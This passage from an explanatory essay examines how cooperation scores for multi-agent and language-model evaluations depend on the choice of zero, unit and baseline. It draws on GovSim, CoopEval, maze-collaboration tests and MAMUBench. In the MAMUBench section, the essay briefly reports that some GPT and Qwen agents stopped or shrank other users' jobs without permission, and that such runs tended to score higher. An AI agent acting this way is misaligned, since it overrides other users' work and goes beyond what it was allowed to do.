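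Shifting every payoff by the same amount can change a ranking by total score when agents play different numbers of games. Suppose agent A plays ten games and averages 1 point, while agent B plays four and averages 2. A leads by 10 points to 8, but if we subtract 1 from every payoff, B leads by 4 points to 0. *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (2009) reports a related effect. In simulations where agents added up their payoffs from all their neighbours, a slight shift in the payoffs noticeably changed how much the population cooperated.

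### Equality

The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, has the same weakness. It is the sum of the payoff gaps between all pairs of agents, with each pair counted twice, divided by twice the number of agents times their total payoff. A coefficient of zero means that all payoffs are equal. For two agents with payoffs of 1 and 3, the gaps add up to 4 and the coefficient is 4/(2 × 2 × 4) = 0.25. Adding 10 to both payoffs doesn't change the gaps but raises the total to 24, so the coefficient falls to about 0.04. If the payoffs are utilities, adding 10 to both has not made the agents any more equal.

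Negative payoffs can push the Gini coefficient above 1, a value it never reaches when no payoff is negative. For payoffs of −2 and 3, for example, it is 2.5. If every agent's payoff is zero, the formula divides zero by zero. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) avoids this by adding a small constant to the average payoff in the denominator, so a population that has lost everything counts as perfectly equal.

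### Measures for shared resources

Several current evaluations take their measures from Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Their agents learned by trial and error to collect apples, which grew back faster where other apples remained. An agent could also hit another with a beam that removed it from the game for 25 steps. Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number could describe the state of such a group, and defined four:

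- **Efficiency** is the number of apples that the whole group collects per time step.
- **Equality** is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' totals.
- **Sustainability** is the average time at which agents collect apples.
- **Peace** is the average number of agents that are in play.

Their results support the argument. Late in training, efficiency and sustainability recovered from an earlier collapse while peace steadily declined. The agents were removing one another from the game, which left fewer to strip the trees.

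Even a score in real units, such as the sustainability measure, needs careful interpretation. A group that collects apples steadily over 1,000 steps scores about 500. A group whose agents each picked only one apple, in the last step, would score 1,000, but it would be odd to call that group twice as sustainable.

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, adapted these measures to language models in a simulation called GovSim. In one scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month, the fish left after the catch double, up to that limit, but the stock collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left. The group can therefore catch 50 tons a month indefinitely. Efficiency is the total catch divided by 600 tons (50 tons a month for 12 months), capped at 100 per cent.

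The figures below are averages over the fishing scenario and two others with the same arithmetic. The models are now old, but the scores illustrate how the measures work.

| Model | Months survived | Gain per agent | Efficiency | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.0 | 20.0 | 16.7% | 91.0% |
| GPT-4 | 3.9 | 31.5 | 26.2% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 66.0 | 55.0% | 94.4% |

Claude 3 Haiku's groups exhausted the resource in the first month, yet they scored 16.7 per cent for efficiency because they caught 100 tons, a sixth of the 600-ton maximum. A group that never fished would keep the lake full for a year but score zero, so a score of zero means that a group caught nothing, not that it failed to cooperate. The maximum is also slightly arbitrary, because a group that caught 50 tons a month for 11 months and then emptied the lake would catch 650 tons.

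The equality scores hardly differ between the groups that destroyed the resource and those that preserved it. With five agents, the lowest possible score is 20 per cent rather than zero, and it occurs when one agent takes everything.

Researchers have since changed these measures. *Theory of Scene* (2026) keeps only two of them for GovSim, the share of rounds that the resource survives and the total number of units harvested. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines five into one score, weighting survival time, survival rate and over-usage at a quarter each, and gain and equality at an eighth each. The paper justifies the larger weights by saying that those measures assess sustainability directly. That priority is reasonable, but it is still a judgement. A group that overharvests the resource in equal shares also earns the full eighth for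 equality.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports both a payoff in dollars and an efficiency score, and the two can conflict. A group earns the highest possible payoff, $1,440, by extracting nothing for 12 rounds, but the same restraint counts as under-use in the efficiency score. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) raises the underlying problem. GovSim showed that groups often fail to preserve a resource, but it left open which benchmark to measure their shortfall against.

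Welfare can also be highest when only some agents cooperate. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses total reward as its measure, rescaled between the lowest and highest totals that each game allows. In one of its games, each agent either keeps 1 point or gives it up to help prevent a disaster. If at least half the agents give, everyone receives 2 points. With four agents, total welfare is 4 if none gives, 3 if one gives, 10 if two give and 8 if all four give. Welfare is therefore higher when two agents cooperate than when all four do, and lower when one cooperates than when none does.

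### Payoffs with a real zero

Many evaluations measure payoffs in something countable, such as fish. Catches are on a ratio scale because zero means that no fish were caught, so it is meaningful to say that GPT-4o's groups harvested 3.3 times as much as Claude 3 Haiku's.

The reply is correct when the Gini coefficient is computed from a resource. Giving an agent ten more fish changes how much it has, whereas adding 10 to its utility only relabels the same outcome. If two agents go from 1 and 3 fish to 11 and 13, the richer agent goes from having three times as much as the poorer to having 18 per cent more, so the fall in the Gini coefficient from 0.25 to 0.04 describes a real change.

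A payoff ratio needs to specify whether it compares final tokens or profit. Suppose two agents start a public goods game with 10 tokens each and finish with 15 and 12. The first has 1.25 times as many tokens as the second but made 2.5 times the profit. Both ratios are meaningful because both quantities have a true zero, which means having no tokens in one case and having gained none in the other.

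Even if a resource has a real zero, the benefit an agent gets from it may not. Suppose an agent has no preference between 40 dollars for certain and a coin flip between 100 dollars and nothing. Going from nothing to 40 dollars then matters as much to the agent as going from 40 to 100, so dollars don't measure how well off it is. Evaluators often tell a model to maximise its average points, in which case the points can serve as the model's utility by stipulation. But the zero is then arbitrary, because adding 10 points to every payoff wouldn't change the choices of a model that followed the instruction perfectly.

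Even when a payoff score has a real zero, its ratios aren't necessarily ratios of cooperativeness. Any group in GovSim can gain 20 units per agent without any restraint, by taking everything in the first month. GPT-4o's groups gained 2.1 times as much as GPT-4's (66.0 against 31.5), but 4 times as much if we count only gains beyond those 20 units (46.0 against 11.5). The evaluator has to decide which of these amounts reflects cooperation, because the size of the catch doesn't determine it.

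### Indices that survive a shift

Some measures avoid the problem of the zero because they use only differences between payoffs, and avoid the problem of the unit because they divide one difference by another. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the gap between the best and worst payoffs has three parts:

*T* − *S* = (*T* − *R*) + (*R* − *P*) + (*P* − *S*)

The first part, *T* − *R*, is what a player gains by exploiting a cooperator, which researchers call greed or temptation. The middle part, *R* − *P*, is what each player gains when both cooperate instead of both defecting. The last part, *P* − *S*, is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector, which researchers call fear or risk. Dividing the middle part by the whole gap gives the cooperation index, (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *S*), which Grinberg and Hristova trace to work by Rapoport and Chammah in 1965.

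In the small game, the index is (2 − 1)/(3 − 0) = 1/3. If we replace every payoff *x* with *ax* + *b*, the *b*s cancel in the subtractions and the *a*s cancel in the division, so the index is still 1/3.

At least one published index fails this test. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Mengel that measures fear as (*P* − *S*)/*P*. This index equals 1 in the small game but 0.09 after we add 10 to every payoff. It may still predict how people behave when they play for money, but it then measures the money, not their utilities.

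Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level approaches the problem differently. They ask how much players would have to care about the group before the best outcome for the group became an equilibrium. To find out, they add α times the group's welfare to each player's payoff and look for the smallest α that works. In the small game, a player gets 2 + 4α from mutual cooperation and 3 + 3α if it switches to defection. Cooperation is at least as good when α is 1 or more, so the selfishness level is 1. Whenever mutual cooperation gives the highest total, the general formula is

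α = (*T* − *R*)/(2*R* − *T* − *S*)

which is the defector's gain divided by the group's loss. A common shift or rescaling cancels here too. The added welfare includes the player's own payoff, so a level of 1 means that players must value a co-player's point half as much as their own.

The two indices can give different answers about which game is harder. Affonso's payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0) give a cooperation index of 0.4, which suggests an easier game than the small one, but a selfishness level of 2, which suggests a harder one. A player who defects against a cooperator in Affonso's game gains 2 points while the group loses only 1, so players need to care a great deal about the group to resist defecting. The cooperation index doesn't capture this, and the selfishness level doesn't capture how bad mutual defection is.

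There is good evidence that the cooperation index tracks something. Hashidate reports an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini that varied only *R*, with *T* fixed at 7, *P* at 2 and *S* at 1. The two indices in the table are computed from these payoffs.

| *R* | Cooperation index | Selfishness level | People who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 23% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 34% |
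| 5 | 0.50 | 1 | 51% |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 60% |

Cooperation rose with the cooperation index but not with the selfishness level. This is because when *R* is 3, the highest total comes from one player exploiting the other (8 points against 6), and when *R* is 4, the totals are equal. In those two games, the selfishness level measures how much a player must care about the group to accept being exploited, rather than to cooperate mutually. In three experiments with 1,993 participants, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) also found that people cooperate more when mutual cooperation offers larger gains over mutual defection (*The role of payoff parameters for cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*).

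However, both indices describe the game, not the agent. The small game has an index of 1/3 whether an agent always cooperates or never does. *Predicting Human Cooperation* (2016) accordingly treats an index of this kind as the "cooperativeness" of a Prisoner's Dilemma. An evaluator can use the indices to check whether two games are similarly demanding before comparing agents' scores across them, but the indices can't replace the scores.

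The same goes for larger games. Apt and Schäfer show that a public goods game with *n* players and a multiplier of *c* has a selfishness level of (1 − *c*/*n*)/(*c* − 1). This level is 1.25 for Großmann and colleagues' game, which has four agents and a multiplier of 1.5, and 0.125 for the ten-agent game with a multiplier of 5 described earlier. Equal contribution shares in the two games therefore need not reflect equal concern for the group.

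### Comparing welfare between agents

So far we have changed all players' payoffs in the same way. But each agent's utility has its own unit, so we can also multiply the focal agent's payoffs by 10 without changing its co-player's.

| Focal agent | Co-player | Original welfare | Welfare after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 2 + 2 = 4 | 20 + 2 = 22 |
| cooperates | defects | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
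| defects | cooperates | 3 + 0 = 3 | 30 + 0 = 30 |
| defects | defects | 1 + 1 = 2 | 10 + 1 = 11 |

The highest total payoff now comes from the focal agent exploiting its co-player instead of from mutual cooperation, although neither player's preferences have changed. An evaluator who scored agents by group welfare would now give the focal agent the highest score for defecting. The selfishness level falls from 1 to about 0.05 because it depends on the same totals. The cooperation index stays at 1/3 for each player because it uses only one player's payoffs at a time.

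Separate shifts matter less, since adding 10 to one player's payoffs raises every total by 10 and doesn't change their order. Ranking outcomes by total welfare therefore requires a shared unit but not a shared zero. Neither is needed for the weaker claim that mutual cooperation is better for both players than mutual defection. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement, and Tewolde and colleagues use it to define success for their cooperation mechanisms. But this standard can't rank mutual cooperation against exploitation, which is better for one player and worse for the other.

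People have long disputed whether a shared unit exists. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could show that one person's satisfaction was greater than another's. He retold the story of a Brahmin who rejected utilitarianism, claiming to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins did not agree with the Brahmin, but he thought that counting people equally was an ethical assumption that science could not prove.

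John Harsanyi, another economist, replied that people compare one another's welfare all the time, by imagining themselves with someone else's circumstances and tastes. He regarded these comparisons as fallible judgements of fact, based on the assumption that human minds work in broadly similar ways. Harsanyi also proved that if a group's preferences over gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions and respect unanimous agreement, then the group's welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem supports adding utilities, but it doesn't determine the weights, and choosing the weights amounts to choosing the units in which each person's utility is measured.

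Later theorists, including Amartya Sen and Kevin Roberts, asked which ways of combining utilities make sense under each assumption about what is comparable. Shilov and colleagues apply those results to the price of anarchy. They first measure each traveller's savings relative to the cost at which that traveller would stay at home, which removes the arbitrary zero. The savings can be added if travellers share a unit. Otherwise, they should be multiplied together, because multiplying one traveller's savings by 10 then multiplies every outcome's score by 10, which doesn't change the ranking.

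The choice affects which policy looks better. In a two-traveller example, Shilov and colleagues compared no toll with a toll of 4 on a congested road. Lower scores are better.

| How the savings are combined | No toll | Toll of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| added | 1.055 | 1.086 |
| multiplied | 1.134 | 1.057 |
| only the worst-off traveller counts | 1.143 | 1.143 |

The multiplied version would also keep mutual cooperation as the best outcome in the small game. Suppose, for illustration, that staying out is worth −1 to each player. If we subtract that value from each player's payoff and multiply the results, mutual cooperation scores 3 × 3 = 9 and every other outcome scores 4. If we multiply the focal agent's utilities by 10, including the value it puts on staying out, the scores become 90 and 40, so mutual cooperation remains best by the same ratio. The method requires knowing what staying out is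 worth, and many games for language models have no such option.

Evaluators of AI agents rarely say which assumption they are making. Tewolde and colleagues describe payoffs as representing each player's preferences, but their contracts transfer points between players as though points were a shared currency. That is sensible if the points stand for money. Harsanyi's assumption of similar minds looks easier to defend for agents that all run on the same model with the same instructions than it does for people. It is harder to defend for a mixture of models. Willis and colleagues have in mind assistants that act for different users, and adding up those assistants' payoffs as welfare means comparing the users, which Robbins thought science could not do. Some evaluators avoid the question by counting cooperative agents instead of adding up their welfare, as Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues do in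 *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025).

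## Choosing the zero and the unit

Payoffs usually have no natural zero, so an evaluator who wants scores from 0 to 1 has to define both ends of the scale. Evaluators usually choose two reference results, called baselines, and report where an agent's result falls between them.

### Normalised scores

If *x* is an agent's raw score, *L* the lower baseline and *U* the upper baseline, the normalised score is

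*z* = (*x* − *L*) / (*U* − *L*)

The normalised score is 0 at the lower baseline and 1 at the upper baseline. In the small Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 1 point if both defect and 2 if both cooperate. With those results as baselines, an agent that averages 1.6 points scores (1.6 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 0.6.

Like the cooperation index, a normalised score stays the same if we replace every payoff *x* with *ax* + *b*. The baselines are payoffs too, so they change in the same way, and the score becomes

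((*ax* + *b*) − (*aL* + *b*)) / ((*aU* + *b*) − (*aL* + *b*)) = *a*(*x* − *L*) / *a*(*U* − *L*) = *z*

Players can even have different units and zeros, provided that the evaluator works out the baselines for each player separately.

A normalised score is a share of the gap between the two baselines, so the agent with 0.6 obtained 60 per cent of the extra points that universal cooperation offers over universal defection. It gained twice as much over universal defection as an agent that scores 0.3, but this does not show that it was twice as cooperative. Moving the lower baseline changes the ratio between the two scores, but moving the upper baseline does not. For example, raising the upper baseline from 2 to 3 points would halve both scores, to 0.3 and 0.15.

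### Where to put the zero

In a hypothetical example, agents A and B average 1.6 and 1.8 points in the small game, and the worst agent in the same evaluation averages 1.4. Universal cooperation counts as 1 throughout.

| Result that counts as 0 | Points | Agent A | Agent B | B's score divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible payoff | 0 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| Universal defection | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.3 |
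| Worst agent tested | 1.4 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Random play | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3 |

If the zero is the lowest possible payoff, anyone can read it off the rules and no agent can score below it. But an agent gets 0 points only if its co-player exploits it in every round. Few agents do that badly, so the scores bunch together near the top.

Random play is a sensible zero for a test of skill, such as escaping a maze, where random actions achieve little. It works less well in a social dilemma, because an agent that chooses at random cooperates half the time. If both players of the small game toss a coin, the four outcomes are equally likely and each player averages 1.5 points, more than the 1 point from universal defection. With random play as the zero, two agents that always defect would score (1 − 1.5)/(2 − 1.5) = −1. They look worse than random agents on this scale, although defecting is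 in each player's own interest in a single round.

If the worst agent tested counts as 0, scores depend on which agents were tested. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), an early benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, reports raw results that illustrate this. In one of its games, Allelopathic Harvest, the best learning method earned 92.4 points per agent when its agents played among themselves. Two others, A3C and V-MPO, earned 63.8 and 33.1, and random agents earned −17.8. If the best result counts as 1 and the worst as 0, A3C scores 0.74 and V-MPO 0.46. Without the random agents, V-MPO becomes the worst and drops to 0, while A3C drops to 0.52.

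The choice of raw score can also make normalisation impossible. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) uses the average return of the focal agents as its main measure. It rejects the total return of all players because some of its games are zero-sum, which means that the players' returns always add up to zero. In those games, any two baselines for the total would be equal, so the formula would divide zero by zero.

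Universal defection is easier to defend as the zero in a social dilemma because selfish players end up there when nothing helps them cooperate. A positive score then means that an agent did better than universal defection.

### CoopEval

Tewolde and colleagues use this zero in their benchmark, CoopEval. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without, which they count as six models. The models played four social dilemmas:

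- The **Prisoner's Dilemma** is the small game described earlier.
- In the **Traveler's Dilemma**, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5 dollars. If the prices differ, the seller with the lower price gets that price plus 2 dollars, and the other seller gets it minus 2 dollars.
- In the **Trust Game**, player 1 has already invested 1 dollar with player 2 and decides whether to invest 4 more. Player 2's business quadruples the investment, and player 2 decides whether to share the proceeds equally, without knowing what player 1 chose.
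- The **Public Goods Game** has three players, and the pool grows by half.

| Game | Points each if all defect (score 0) | Points each if all cooperate (score 1) | Raw value of one normalised point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Trust Game | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Public Goods Game | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

In each game, the only Nash equilibrium of a single round is for every player to defect. Tewolde and colleagues added four families of mechanism that could make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player. They ran every combination of models three times, which took 8,586 decisions per model. The scores below are averages over all models and games.

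| Mechanism | What it adds to the game | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 0.072 |
| Reputation, fuller version | a new co-player each round, with a record of its past moves and those of its earlier partners | 0.227 |
| Reputation, simpler version | a new co-player each round, with a record of its own past rounds only | 0.321 |
| Repetition | the same co-player for many rounds | 0.587 |
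| Mediation | a third party that players can allow to move for them, following a published plan | 0.695 |
| Contracts | payments between players that depend on their moves | 0.801 |

The models proposed the mediators' plans and the contracts, and voted on them. Tewolde and colleagues proved that mediation, contracts, repetition and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain full cooperation among selfish players, so they were surprised that the mechanisms' results differed so much. Fuller information about reputation seems to have lowered the score, although the margins around the two reputation scores overlap.

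Without a mechanism, the models obtained about 7 per cent of the gain available from universal cooperation. With contracts they obtained about 80 per cent, which is 11 times as much. This ratio depends on where zero is set. Suppose all the scores came from the small Prisoner's Dilemma, where a normalised point is worth 1 raw point and the lower baseline is 1. The average payoffs would be 1.072 without a mechanism and 1.801 with contracts, which is only 1.68 times as much. Both ratios are correct, but the first compares gains over universal defection and the second compares total points, whose zero is arbitrary.

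A ratio of two differences avoids this problem. Contracts raised the average normalised score by 0.729 and repetition raised it by 0.515, so contracts added about 1.4 times as much. The ratio is the same for the payoffs, since 1.801 − 1.072 is still 0.729 and 1.587 − 1.072 is 0.515.

The ratio of 11 is also fragile because its denominator is small. Tewolde and colleagues give the score without a mechanism as 0.072 ± 0.015. Across that margin, the ratio would range from about 9 to 14, whereas the difference of 0.729 would change by at most 0.015.

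### Scores above 1 and below 0

A single agent can score outside the range between the two baselines. In the small game, an agent that exploits a cooperator gets 3 points, a normalised score of 2, and the cooperator gets 0 points, a normalised score of −1. GPT-4o's average of −0.132 without a mechanism means it would have earned more if everyone had always defected. Ratios are useful only when both scores are above zero. GPT-5.2 scored 0.143, which is about −1.1 times GPT-4o's score, but that ratio has no sensible meaning as a comparison of how cooperative they are.

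Contracts can also raise an agent's score above 1, because the agent can collect payments on top of what it earns in the game. The two versions of Gemini 3 Flash scored 1.138 and 1.055 with contracts. They did not create extra welfare. In all four games, no outcome has a higher total than universal cooperation, and payments only move points between players, so if one agent scores above 1, another must score below 1.

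The average over all players, by contrast, always stays between 0 and 1 in these games, but it can hide exploitation. If player 1 invests in the Trust Game and player 2 keeps all the proceeds, player 1 gets nothing and player 2 gets 20 dollars. Their normalised scores are about −0.67 and 2.67, which average exactly 1, the same as if both had cooperated.

### One agent as the reference

Some evaluations compare agents that work together with one agent that does the whole job. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, did this with 32 language models and a set of mazes. Each maze was a grid of six by six cells, about 30 per cent of them walls, with a typical solution of seven to nine steps. They tested each model in three ways:

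1. The model solved mazes alone with a complete map.
2. It solved mazes alone with two maps, each of which hid about half the cells. Together the two maps showed everything.
3. It worked with a copy of itself. Each copy saw only one of the two incomplete maps, and both had to agree on every move.

The pairs could talk for up to 50 turns in any way they liked, and another model then extracted the agreed route from the conversation. Davidson and colleagues ran each test 100 times per model and scored the results as

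(*a* − *b*) / *a*

where *a* is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and *b* is the distance still to go from the last valid position. This is a normalised score in which staying at the start counts as 0 and reaching the goal counts as 1. If the shortest route has eight steps and a pair stops two steps short, it scores 0.75. If it wanders off and ends ten steps away, it scores −0.25. A zero does not mean that the agents failed to cooperate, because two agents could exchange their maps helpfully and still never make a valid move.

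Most models scored above 0.5 alone with a complete map, and about half were close to perfect. About a third did significantly worse with two incomplete maps. Nearly all of them did worse again when they had to work with a copy of themselves, and small models trained to imitate larger ones often lost the most. Some failures came from simple misunderstandings, as in one conversation between two copies of Grok 3 where one gave positions as row and column and the other took them as column and row.

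The second test is the fairer reference for collaboration, because a model that struggles to combine two maps would struggle in any setting. But an evaluator still has to decide what value to give a model's performance alone. If it is set to 0, nearly every model has a negative score for collaboration. If it is set to 1, the score is the share of its solo performance that a model keeps. Differences and shares can rank models differently. In an invented example, one model scores 0.9 alone and 0.6 in a pair, while another scores 0.5 alone and 0.3 in a pair. The first loses more (0.3 against 0.2) but keeps a larger share (67 per cent against 60).

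Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) also reports that two models working together performed worse than one alone, this time at programming.

### One agent for everyone

When people who share a resource each have their own agent, the natural comparison is with a single agent that acts for all of them. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared such an agent, which they call the coordinator, with teams in which each agent served one user. They let the agents exchange messages in only some teams. They tested up to five recent models in 77 scenarios, 74 of which make up the MAMUBench benchmark, and by default ran each scenario 20 times for each arrangement.

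The scenarios belong to four environments. Researchers' agents share a budget for running jobs overnight, and developers' agents compete to merge code before a deadline. Patients' agents seek urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, where a booking counts as a success only if the clinic also finds a new time for the patient it displaces. Personal assistants arrange a group order or trip in which one user has a special request. The teams in the table could exchange messages. Scores are percentages of the best achievable result, and the last column is the team's score divided by the coordinator's.

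| Environment | Model | Team | Coordinator | Team's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight jobs | Claude Opus 5 | 30% | 64% | 47% |
| Overnight jobs | Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 32% | 38% |
| Merging code | Claude Opus 5 | 81% | 92% | 88% |
| Merging code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 93% | 84% |
| Clinic | Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 84.3% | 84% |
| Clinic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.3% | 74.2% | 88% |

In the fourth environment, the coordinator honoured the special request about twice as often as the teams did.

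With overnight jobs, Opus 5's teams achieved 2.5 times as much as Sonnet 5's, but only 1.25 times as much when each team's result is divided by its own coordinator's. Much of the difference between the two models therefore also appears when one agent does all the work. In the clinic, the two measures rank the models differently. Opus 5's teams had the higher success rate, but Sonnet 5's teams came closer to their own coordinator's result.

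For overnight jobs, the best achievable result also depends on the researchers' judgement. Paliskara and colleagues gave each job a value and calculated which jobs would be worth most within the budget. The agents never saw these values and had to infer them from what their users said about deadlines and consequences. A score of zero here means that the agents completed no jobs of value, but they may have failed in different ways. In teams of 16, only 10 per cent of Sonnet 5's agents did anything, compared with 66 per cent in teams of four.

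A higher score did not always mean better teamwork either. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

The coordinator's result is a useful reference, but a team can exceed it. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent in a team to insist on a same-day booking, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending a call. Success rose to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5, which were 113 and 124 per cent of their coordinators' results. A coordinator with similar instructions might have improved too.

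An experiment with the personal assistants shows why a zero sometimes has to come from a control group. Agents often placed the group's order before reading their messages, so Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed runs with a rule that blocked this. With Opus 5, 73.1 per cent of the repeated runs honoured the request. But 45.5 per cent did so when the researchers repeated them without the rule, because outcomes vary by chance. If a plain repeat counts as 0 and complete success as 1, the rule scores (73.1 − 45.5)/(100 − 45.5), or about 0.51.

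### Averaging across games

The unit of a score matters most when an evaluator averages results from several games. One normalised point equals 6 raw points in the Trust Game and 0.5 in the Public Goods Game, so a raw average gives 12 times as much weight to the same normalised gain in the Trust Game. The two agents below are invented, but the payoffs come from CoopEval's four games.

| Game | Agent A, normalised | Agent B, normalised | Agent A, raw | Agent B, raw |
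|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 0.8 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trust Game | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5.2 | 9.4 |
| Public Goods Game | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| **Average** | **0.65** | **0.525** | **3.2** | **3.8** |

Agent A leads on the normalised average and agent B on the raw average. A has twice B's normalised score in three of the four games, but on the raw average B's 4.2-point lead in the Trust Game outweighs A's leads in the other three. If the designers of the Public Goods Game had multiplied its payoffs by 100, A would lead on the raw average too.

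The normalised average is better because it doesn't depend on such choices. It isn't neutral, though, because it treats closing the gap between universal defection and universal cooperation as equally valuable in every game. An evaluator who cares more about trust than about pricing could reasonably choose other weights. The games also don't influence the result equally, since an agent can score up to 2.67 by exploiting its co-player in the Trust Game but at most 1.33 in the Traveler's Dilemma.

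Another way to deal with the unit is to use the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores. Multiplying every agent's payoff in one game by 100 changes all their geometric means by the same factor, so the agents' order and the ratios between their means stay the same. In the example, the geometric means of the raw payoffs are about 2.76 for A and 2.67 for B, and no change of units can put B ahead.

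Changing the zero can reverse a ranking by geometric mean. If we add 10 to every payoff, the geometric means become about 13.1 for A and 13.4 for B. A geometric mean therefore makes sense only when the scores have a meaningful zero, such as the number of fish caught, or when the evaluator has chosen a zero and is willing to defend it.

The geometric mean of normalised scores fixes the zero but causes other problems. A single score of 0 makes the whole mean 0, however well the agent did elsewhere, and a score slightly above 0 lowers it almost as much. With negative scores like GPT-4o's, the mean may be undefined, or the signs of two negative scores may cancel and make the result look like a success.

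### Measures with a zero of their own

Statistical measures of how agents relate to one another seem to avoid the need to choose a baseline, because their zero has a fixed mathematical meaning. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) defines several. One is the correlation between two players' rewards across different line-ups of agents. It is 1 for members of a team who share their rewards and −1 for opponents in a two-sided zero-sum game. Shifting or rescaling either player's rewards also leaves the correlation unchanged.

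Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo point out that a correlation of zero doesn't mean that the players have no effect on each other. Suppose one player's rewards in three line-ups are −1, 0 and 1, and the other's are 1, 0 and 1. The correlation is zero, although the first player's reward always determines the second's.

A correlation of 1 doesn't require any cooperation either. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo imagine two agents in separate mazes, neither aware of the other. If both receive the average of their two rewards, what they receive correlates perfectly without any social behaviour.

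In the small game, even the sign of a score can be misleading. Suppose an agent plays ten rounds against a co-player that always cooperates and ten against a co-player that always defects.

| Agent | Points against a cooperator (agent, co-player) | Points against a defector (agent, co-player) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 20, 20 | 0, 30 | −1 |
| Always defects | 30, 0 | 10, 10 | −1 |
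| Tit-for-tat | 20, 20 | 9, 12 | 1 |

The most generous agent and the most selfish one get the same score. The measure picks out tit-for-tat because that strategy makes its co-player's success depend on cooperation, which is an interesting property but not the same as being cooperative.

Measures of dependence between the agents' actions have a similar weakness. Mutual information, for example, measures how much seeing one agent's move reduces uncertainty about the other's, and it is zero when the moves are independent. It is also zero when both agents always cooperate, since their moves never vary. It reaches its highest possible value when both agents take their moves from the same random signal, whether or not they help each other. Shared information may come from a common source, so Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo do not accept it as proof of interaction.

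One proposal is to put an agent among different co-players and measure how much its actions change. This is a better test of whether the agent responds to others, but an agent that cooperates with everyone would still score zero.

Their measure of "cooperative anticipation" comes closer to measuring cooperation. It takes the total two agents earn together and subtracts what each earns with a partner that acts at random. They define it for members of the same team, but the calculation also works for the small game. Two agents that always cooperate earn 4 points together, and each would average 1 point with a random partner, so the difference is 4 − 2 = 2. For two agents that always defect, it is 2 − 4 = −2.

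If two agents cooperate with fixed probabilities *p* and *q*, the difference is 2(*p* + *q*) − 2. It is zero when they cooperate half the time on average, because a random partner cooperates that often. The measure's baseline is therefore random play.

### Unreliable baselines

CoopEval's baselines come from the payoff tables, so they contain no error. When an evaluator has to measure a baseline, any measurement error carries over to the scores. If all agents share the same two baselines, as in CoopEval, an error moves all their scores together and cannot change their order as long as the upper baseline stays above the lower one. If each model has its own baseline, as in the maze experiment, the errors differ between models and can change the ranking. With 100 mazes per test, a measured success rate of 90 per cent has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and comparing it with a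 second measurement adds uncertainty.

The problem is worst when the baselines are close together. In the clinic experiment, one could measure what communication adds by scoring a team that cannot exchange messages as 0 and the coordinator as 1. For Opus 5, teams without messages succeeded in 81.0 per cent of cases and the coordinator in 84.3 per cent, while teams that could exchange messages succeeded in only 69.5 per cent. (The figures for the two kinds of team come from the runs that both completed.) The normalised score would be −11.5/3.3, or about −3.5. If the coordinator's rate had been 2 points lower, the score would have been about −8.8. The loss of 11.5 points is much easier to interpret, and Paliskara and colleagues give it a 95 per cent interval of 9 to 14 points.

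The silent baseline can even score higher than the coordinator baseline. When information about patients arrived in several calls, Qwen3.8-max's silent teams succeeded in 72.5 per cent of cases and its coordinator in 70.3 per cent. It is unclear which is better, since the true difference could plausibly be anything from 5 points in the coordinator's favour to 8.9 points in the silent teams' favour. With these baselines, a team that succeeded in 68 per cent of cases would score (68 − 72.5)/(70.3 − 72.5), or about 2, despite doing worse than both.

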